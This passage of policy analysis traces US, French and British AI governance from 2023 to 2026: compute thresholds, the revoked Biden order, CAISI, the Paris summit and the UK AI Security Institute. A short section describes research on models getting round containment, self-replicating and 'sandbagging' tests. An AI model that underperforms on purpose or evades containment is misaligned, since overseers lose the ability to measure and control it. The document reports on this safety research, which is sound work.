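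According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that better algorithms, and not only more computing power, had produced much of the recent progress. A regulator relying only on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold would miss some capable models, and McCandlish said that the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

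Biden made the compute threshold in the 2023 order provisional, so its flaw was not necessarily fatal. He told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Commerce could have moved the threshold to 10^25, or added a test based on capabilities, without asking Congress or waiting for a new order.

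It is less clear whether Commerce would have done so in time. When it proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it kept the figure of 10^26. It would also have had little evidence, because companies below the reporting threshold would not have had to report, and IT之家 notes that AI laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. The cluster reports would have helped a little, because a cluster at the order's threshold could in theory perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Commerce would therefore have known who had the machines to train such models quickly, but not how the models behaved in tests.

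Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would require more companies to report, some of them for harmless models, and the problem would return as algorithms improved further. This seems a good reason to use computing power only to decide which models to examine more closely, as the 2023 order roughly did.

### Revocation and replacement

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in one line of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. The notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* identify the line as section 2(ggg). They also show that Trump left a separate AI order in place until July. Biden had signed that order on 14 January to speed up the building of data centres.

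Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that American leadership required AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that some existing policies acted as barriers to innovation. The order made it United States policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

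Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the 2023 order and find whatever conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government buys and uses AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

KSL's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence 'free from ideological bias'* noted that Trump did not name any of the policies supposedly holding AI back. He also did not say that catastrophic risks were exaggerated, and his order does not mention them. The order keeps the general legal definition of AI that Biden had used, a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives", but has no equivalent of the dual-use foundation model. Dropping that category also removed the only clause in the definitions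 about a system that escapes human control. This is framing by omission, as Entman describes it, and it may have had more effect than openly arguing against frontier risk.

Revoking the order did not undo everything that officials had done under it. Most of its deadlines had been 90 to 270 days, and the order was almost fifteen months old. The main pieces fared differently:

| Part of the 2023 order | By January 2025 | After the revocation |
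|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cluster owners | Commerce had proposed a permanent rule but not completed it | The duty lapsed |
| Guides to generative AI and secure software | NIST had published them in July 2024 | Still available, and voluntary as before |
| Study of models with public weights | Commerce had advised monitoring them without restricting them for the time being | Already complete |
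| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | The budget office had issued both memoranda | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | The White House had published a framework | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | Biden had signed it in October 2024 | A separate document, which the revocation did not cancel |

Parts of the older approach survived in the rules for agencies. According to Fortune (2025), Biden's version required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. The budget office's replacement rules placed much more emphasis on rapid adoption, but still required agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it for decisions with serious consequences for people.

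The reporting duty was the only clear legal loss. Companies that had been required to tell the government about dangerous capabilities could now choose whether to do so.

### Whether the order was a burden

The administration called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" in its fact sheet on the January order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025). It said they imposed government control over AI development and would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration objected to ideological bias as well as cost. JD Vance brought a similar message to the Paris summit in February.

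Some supporters outside the government welcomed the revocation for another reason. In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that "AI doomers & decels" had worked hard for the order. "Decels" are people who want to slow AI down. Gourley agreed that AI had many problems but thought most of them called for faster innovation. He saw the order as the work of people worried about frontier risk, though most of its pages were about other things.

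The charge of government control is hard to defend as a description of the duties on developers. The reporting rules applied to companies that could afford some of the largest training runs in the world. These companies had to describe their security and share test results, much of which a careful developer would already have had on file, but they did not have to change their models or wait for permission. Paying a few staff to write the reports would cost very little compared with a training run of that size.

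The complaint is more persuasive about where the order might have led. Biden had asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction. Other officials had to work out how to make AI risk guidelines mandatory for power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. A company reading those passages in 2023 could reasonably expect more rules. The order also raised a constitutional worry, because Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies and Biden was using it to collect safety test results from software companies without a new vote.

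But fear of later rules is a better reason to oppose those rules when someone proposes them than to cancel the reports, which were the government's only compulsory source of information about the models. By June 2026 Trump had signed his own order on the security of advanced AI, so the government evidently still needed such information. Judging by its text, the 2023 order was broad and somewhat open-ended, but it required little of AI developers.

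### The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in the weeks after Biden signed the 2023 order. The institute developed tests for advanced models, wrote voluntary guidance and worked with similar bodies abroad. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. Like its British counterpart, it had no power to regulate. The institute outlived the order's revocation partly because the order had not established it.

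Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a written statement quoted by FedScoop, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while making sure that commercial systems stayed secure.

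It is unclear which standards Lutnick meant, since the institute's guidance had been voluntary. That evening he told guests at an awards dinner that CAISI would be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). This description would also have fit the old institute.

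The new mandate kept the centre inside NIST and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). CAISI would develop guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate their models. Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Two of its jobs were more nationalist. It would assess foreign AI systems, including whether adversaries might use them for "malign foreign influence", and oppose what Commerce considered burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

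Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop judged that the centre's primary role was more or less the same. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI and continued safety evaluations. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

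Both readings are partly right. A scientist who tested models for help with cyberattacks in May 2025 could expect to be doing much the same work in July. The standard for choosing the next project changed more. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already measure, and all three examples involve human attackers rather than loss of control. The wording does not forbid CAISI from studying a model that deceives its testers, and such behaviour might count as demonstrable once a laboratory has shown it. But a manager with a limited budget would have found it easier to justify another cyber test.

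Later events support the case for continuity in testing. The agreements with companies survived, although CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that CAISI renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directions. In 2026 the centre signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

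The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as helping with testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems", where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The centre's three names suggest that American policy moved from safety to innovation to superintelligence, but for the last of these steps officials changed only one term in this phrase, replacing the "AI" of the June 2025 version with "SI".

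### The AI Action Plan

"Winning the AI Race", the action plan that Trump had requested in January, appeared on 23 July 2025. The law firm Skadden (2025) summarised its approach as deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls, with the federal government driving development. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It presents AI as a race that the United States has to win, and is the fullest American statement of the innovation framing in these years.

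The plan nevertheless acknowledges, in a section on national security, that the most powerful frontier models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers and other agencies with relevant expertise. CAISI and the national security agencies would keep the tests up to date, and the government would recruit leading AI researchers to help. CAISI would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

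The plan treated biological weapons much as the 2023 order had. It called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The biggest difference was in how the government would learn about the models. Biden had required companies to report their test results, while Trump's officials would test models that companies agreed to share.

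Another passage in the plan comes closer to the agent view. The White House noted that even the people who build frontier models often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes the models hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It proposed research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways of controlling AI systems. Its stated reason was reliability. An army cannot depend on a system it does not understand, even if that system would never resist its operators. Research on control would probably help with both unreliability and resistance, so people worried about loss of control had some reason to welcome the plan, although it hardly used their arguments.

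The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Biden's policy on discrimination and social harm was therefore cut back more than his policy on weapons, which fits the complaint about "engineered social agendas" in the January order. The government gave up compulsory reporting and much of the civil rights agenda but kept a programme for testing dangerous capabilities, so "retreat from AI safety" is an imprecise description of American policy in 2025.

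Federal funding for AI measurement was modest. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI and so a weak source, counts 17 tasks for CAISI in the plan and puts the related funding at $55 million. It compares this with $293 million for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

With no federal law on frontier models, state legislatures had begun to write their own. The Action Plan had suggested that states with burdensome AI rules should lose some federal funding. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

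Trump tried another approach in December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He began by recalling that he had revoked what he called Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry", and treated the states as the next obstacle. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

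The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force AI models to give false answers. The law is a typical product rule that makes companies responsible for how their systems affect job applicants, tenants and patients. The administration argued that fifty different sets of such rules would be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. This argument about burden is stronger than the one against the 2023 order, because state laws differ and can carry penalties. It applies less well to laws on frontier models, which affect a few very large companies.

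A president cannot override a state law by executive order. Only Congress, a court or an agency acting within its legal powers can do that, so the December order worked mainly as a threat, which did not stop the states. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

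California may go further. In November 2026 its government published recommendations for compulsory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, a power Biden's order gave to no one. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and a frequent opponent of Trump, blamed the federal government for leaving regulation to the companies.

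## The Paris summit, February 2025

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. That summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a much wider subject. France, which co-chaired it with India, called it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that "action" meant adopting AI and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, far more than at Bletchley Park.

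### How France redesigned the meeting

France organised the summit around five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) described this scope as broader than that of the first two summits. Frontier risk was not a separate topic and had to fit under trust or governance. A working group on governance, with members from 29 states as well as companies and civil society, spent seven months looking for points of consensus. It aimed to map the whole field, from technical standards to safety frameworks and ethics guidelines, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

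People who wanted to discuss frontier risk mostly did so elsewhere in the city. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out about a week earlier, but the organisers gave it a back room, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the summit, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He recalled that participants hastily booked hotels for talks on security threats and on companies' safety frameworks. Paris was the deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, yet, as CSIS observed, none of the companies presented one at the official event, and they showed new products instead.

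The size of the meeting partly explains its agenda. Most of the countries in Paris had no frontier developer to supervise, and cheap access to AI probably mattered more to them than testing models for deception. A large guest list also suited Macron, who wanted investors. In his speech on 10 February, he described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, and used the slogan "plug baby, plug" to boast of France's nuclear electricity.

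### What the governments signed

The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six paragraphs and is not binding. Its first priority is access to AI. The signatories want to reduce digital divides and help developing countries build their own AI capacity, which continues the goal of "inclusivity" from the Seoul summit.

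The signatories also favoured open AI models, within each country's own rules. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a ministry in Nairobi or a small company in Lyon can adapt one without depending on an American supplier. The signatories did not mention that a developer cannot recall such a model or keep its safeguards in place, a drawback American officials had studied under the 2023 order.

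Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It is meant to support shared data, computing power, audits and technical help. On work, the governments agreed to create a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, training and working conditions. They also discussed energy, which no earlier summit had done, and welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency to track how much power AI uses.

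In the passage on governance, participants reaffirmed their commitment to two initiatives from a UN agreement, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, and said they wanted to avoid duplicating existing efforts. They called for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

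Little of this fits neatly into one of the four framings. The priority on "industrial recovery and development" reflects the innovation framing, and the wording on consumers reflects the product framing. But the main concern is distribution, meaning which countries and people get to use AI and who bears its burdens.

Counts of the signatories vary. The Élysée's list of 11 February 2025 names 57 states, with Estonia listed twice, and also includes international bodies and private organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face. An undated list from the Prime Minister of Canada, which appears to be later, adds Cambodia, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Its 58 states and two union bodies make 60 signatories, which probably explains the "60 countries" in press reports from the summit. China is on both lists.

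### What was left of safety

The signatories still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and wrote that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety. They used the verb "note" for the voluntary commitments companies had made there, which diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it.

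The only thing the Paris text calls a risk is AI's effect on "information integrity", meaning roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. It does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, biological weapons, loss of control, pre-deployment evaluation, thresholds, or a special responsibility for the developers of powerful systems. Less than nine months earlier, ministers in Seoul had written about a model's propensity to evade human oversight, but the agent view is missing from the Paris text.

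American pressure is one possible reason for the omissions. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times, published on the summit's first day, that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If so, only existential risk was left out, since the published text covers the environment and cites the UN repeatedly. American pressure may have had little to do with that omission either. EU governments had unanimously approved what the Commission called the final version by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), and the Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned extinction either. France's choice of topics months earlier seems a more likely cause of most of the omissions.

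### Pledges and public money

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the coming years. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described the whole sum as private investment. That description is imprecise, because the United Arab Emirates would fund the largest item, a data-centre campus that the French presidency valued at €30 billion to €50 billion (Fortune, 2025). The Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged another €20 billion.

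Some of the money was not new. Reuters' list of the pledges includes more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had promised in May 2024. By June 2026, other investors were planning to go beyond their Paris pledges. Brookfield planned to raise its total to €30 billion, according to Reuters' *Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, were about to choose a second site worth about €7.5 billion.

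France's own budget was much smaller. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed it in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced, and had used only 35 percent of that by the end of June 2025 because most of the schemes started slowly. The auditors thought the summit had improved France's standing abroad, but they found that the strategy had done little to spread AI among ordinary businesses, which had been its central aim.

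On 11 February the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. A group of more than 60 European companies and investors pledged three-quarters of that, and the Commission was to add €50 billion, according to CSIS. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes one part, a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU budget would take on some of the risk to attract other investors, and the Commission's first contribution would come from existing programmes.

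| Announcement or budget | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| French pledges, February 2025 | €109 billion | Companies and foreign investors, over several years |
| InvestAI, business share | €150 billion | Pledges by European companies and investors |
| InvestAI, Commission share | €50 billion | Money to be mobilised, at first from existing EU programmes |
| French AI strategy, 2023 to 2025 | €1.1 billion | The French state, which had used 35 percent by mid-2025 |

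The amount in the first row is about a hundred times the amount in the last. The two pay for different things, but the comparison shows that a summit total is a poor guide to a government's own spending. The gigafactories are meant for training "the most complex, very large" models, so European leaders were planning to build frontier models in the same week that they signed a statement that did not mention the particular dangers of such models.

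The EU was turning towards simpler rules as well. That month it gave up its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a commentary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green noted that American businesses had criticised the proposal, and suspected that American pressure, including the threat of tariffs, was moving the EU towards lighter regulation. Macron also wanted less red tape, but he said at the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

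### JD Vance's speech

The American vice-president spoke on 11 February. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He had come to talk about AI opportunity. The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), has him announce four main points, which he developed over about fifteen minutes:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice. The most powerful systems would be built in America, with American chips.
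2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Vance complained about the EU's rules on online content and about its privacy law, which he said burdened small companies with endless legal costs.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of censorship. His example was an image generator that had shown George Washington as black.
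4. AI would help workers. It would make them more productive and better paid, and would "never replace human beings".

Vance's remark about "hand-wringing about safety" comes from a passage on energy, in which he argued that winning would depend on power plants and chip factories. He also said that the companies asking for safety rules were very often the ones that already dominated the market, so governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. That question is fair, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. The concern is weaker for rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as the reporting duties in the 2023 order. Tasioulas and colleagues pointed out that a government worried about dominant companies should also enforce competition law against them, and they doubted that the Trump administration would.

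Vance acknowledged some dangers. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and warned that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes would let them into a country's information systems. These remarks used the security framing, though most of the speech was about innovation. Near the end he recalled holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones, and applied the comparison to AI. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window".

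The comparison covers misuse well. It leaves out loss of control, since a sword does nothing unless somebody picks it up.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Neither country signed the statement. The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and Vance's speech makes that plausible. His complaint about regulation is a weaker explanation, because the statement does not regulate anything. He and the signatories both wanted AI to help workers and were wary of a market dominated by a few companies.

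Britain briefly explained its position. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and felt that it did not address harder questions about national security. Downing Street spoke of the balance between "opportunity and security" and denied that it was following the Americans. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords almost the same explanation in writing, and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

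The statement's text supports the objection about security. It does not mention cyberattacks or weapons, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The earlier summits had the same limit, but governments there still warned about terrorists with biological weapons. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", so a British minister could reasonably think the Paris statement covered too little.

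The objection about governance is weaker, since the declaration Britain signed at Bletchley was just as unenforceable. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington, and UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. No public document settles whether alignment with Washington was a motive. Britain did sign the sustainability agreement, which suggests it did not share the American dislike of green language.

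Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused. Saudi Arabia, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is missing from both published lists, though this may not mean that it refused.

### How people judged the summit

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign a text it considered vague and unambitious. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk just as the leading companies were saying that AI able to match people at nearly all intellectual work might be close.

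"Excised" is accurate for frontier risk in the Paris statement, but too strong for safety in general, given the passage on trust and the praise for the earlier summits. The charge of vagueness is also fair, though it would have been nearly as fair at Bletchley. The summits differed in what they produced besides these texts. Bletchley produced a plan for testing models and a scientific report on their dangers, while Paris produced a public-interest platform and some observatories. Someone who thinks frontier AI could soon cause a catastrophe has good reason to regret this change.

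Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from what they called the "AI safety" rhetoric of existential threats, and the attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. Their description of the earlier rhetoric fits Sunak's speeches better than the Bletchley Declaration, which also covered fairness, bias and privacy. The Paris summit added energy to the subjects covered, but the governments attached few obligations to the wider set of values. On most of the values other than energy, they agreed to further study or discussion. For workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI, they agreed to a network of observatories. They mentioned consumers only in a list, in the same month that the EU dropped its liability proposal.

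Like Amodei, the Oxford authors called the summit a missed opportunity, but their complaint was that the leading democracies had not agreed on a common approach to regulation. The most favorable verdict came from the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised Vance for rejecting European-style precautionary rules.

Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering a request to end the summits and rely on the United Nations and other existing bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against putting Bletchley's goals back into the next summit. He preferred a separate process, limited to the most advanced models and run with security experts, because a narrow programme would threaten the American agenda less than broad regulation. Britain was already moving that way, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within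 days of the Paris summit.

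## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the government declined to sign the Paris statement. It was the body's fourth name in 22 months. Kyle's claim that the institute's work would stay the same was partly right, as was critics' claim that the government was giving up part of AI safety.

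### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Its jobs were to research AI safety, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the institute kept only the safety research. The other two jobs stayed in the science department, as the UK government explained in the institute's founding paper. This change removed more of the body's work than the 2025 renaming did.

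Most of the taskforce's staff moved to the institute. The taskforce's researchers became the core of the new organisation, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth remained chair through both that change and the renaming in 2025.

In the founding paper, the government also defined the two terms later in dispute. "AI safety" meant understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal information about them. Kyle used "security" differently, to mean protecting the country from people who attack it with AI. Neither sense clearly covers harm that a model causes without any attack, which the 2023 definition of safety did cover. People worried about loss of control therefore had some reason to dislike the new name even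 before they knew the institute's plans.

### The mandate in three documents

The founding paper set out four areas for testing: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The UK government announced the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which was much less systematic. In May 2025 the institute described its work in detail in *Our Research Agenda*.

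| Area | Founding paper, November 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main part of misuse | Central | Cyber misuse and dual-use science | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | New criminal misuse team | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of effects on society | Ruled out as a focus | No research area | Moved to other programmes |
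| Privacy | Part of effects on society | Not mentioned | No research area | Dropped |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of both misuse and effects on society | Not mentioned | Human influence | Kept |
| Wider effects on society | Democracy and trust in institutions | Only attacks on institutions and democratic values | Societal resilience, including jobs and markets | Kept, with a new emphasis |
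| Strength of safeguards | One of the four areas | Not mentioned | Safeguard analysis | Kept |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | Not mentioned | Autonomous systems, control and alignment | Kept and expanded |

The research agenda is much broader than the press release, which gave the impression that the government had cut the institute back to weapons, hacking and crime. The difference is greatest on loss of control, which the founding paper covered in a single paragraph and the agenda covers in three programmes.

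One team studies autonomous systems, asking whether a model could get round the measures meant to contain it and whether it has any tendency to try. The team built 50 tasks to measure how close models are to copying themselves across the internet. It also looks for "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

The control team assumes that a developer's model may be misaligned, and works on monitoring and restricting it so that it cannot do serious damage. The alignment team tries to make models honest, and wants methods that would still work for systems far more capable than people. The institute justified this work by saying that it knows of no reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. This is the agent view, and the AI Security Institute was spending public money on work based on it.

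The institute's work on society also went beyond crime. It described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, covering overreliance on AI, instability when many AI agents interact in a market, and threats to the economy from changes in employment. As part of its research on human influence, it studied emotional attachment to chatbots. In its survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that a chatbot should disclose that it is not human and should not express emotions.

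The institute included these subjects by selecting risks that could either cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Mass unemployment could meet the first criterion without meeting the second. Bias arguably could too, if one model screened job applicants for half the country's employers, so the criteria alone do not explain why the institute dropped bias from its work and added unemployment.

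### What Kyle said about the change

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the announcement. In the same press release, his department said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if bias had never been part of the institute's work.

Bias was part of the institute's original mandate. The founding paper listed biased outputs, biased reasoning and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would probably test for, and suggested tools for finding bias in training data. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Kyle was therefore wrong about the institute's mandate, though he was roughly right about its daily work if it had done little on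 bias in its first fifteen months.

Excluding freedom of speech was stranger, because the founding paper had not made it an area for testing. The nearest subjects were large-scale disinformation and effects on democracy. The institute therefore had no planned work on free speech to drop. The exclusion may have been meant for Washington, since JD Vance had complained about censorship in his Paris speech that week, but no public document confirms this.

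Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

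The institute sees leading models before their release, so it could have tested them for discrimination. Kyle moved bias to those programmes instead, but as he described them, neither would test unreleased models for discrimination, and he named nobody else to do it.

He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, "open or closed", wherever they came from. The institute's scope had included openly available models since 2023, but the emphasis on country of origin was new. He said in the statement that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to examine everyone's models.

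At the end of the letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves". He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks and could not ignore them. In the statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". None of this was in the press release, which covered the threat from criminals but not the risk of loss of control that Kyle raised with MPs.

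### The critics and Hogarth's defence

The announcement worried people who work on the harm AI already does. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. He was unsure whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

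Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, focused on the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. She welcomed signs that it might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. Such models have security weaknesses, and an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. But she warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could make the models look ready for military use when they were not. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

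Her concern had some basis in the press release, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and quoted Dario Amodei hoping that government agencies would use his company's assistant, Claude. A separate unit handled that agreement, but the same department wanted Anthropic as a partner for economic growth and depended on the company's goodwill to test its models.

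Hogarth had argued for the new name in the announcement. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said, adding that its scientists had always concentrated on serious risks to the public. The founding paper partly supports him. In it, the government argued that only the state could run tests related to national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge. But the government also wrote that both safety and security were in scope, and it included effects on society as well as misuse. Hogarth's description fits the parts of the institute that remained better than the original plan.

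One reasonable argument for a narrower institute, which neither he nor Kyle made very clearly, is that a small team should do what others cannot, and a university can study bias in a published model without security clearance. That defence would have been more candid than saying nothing had changed.

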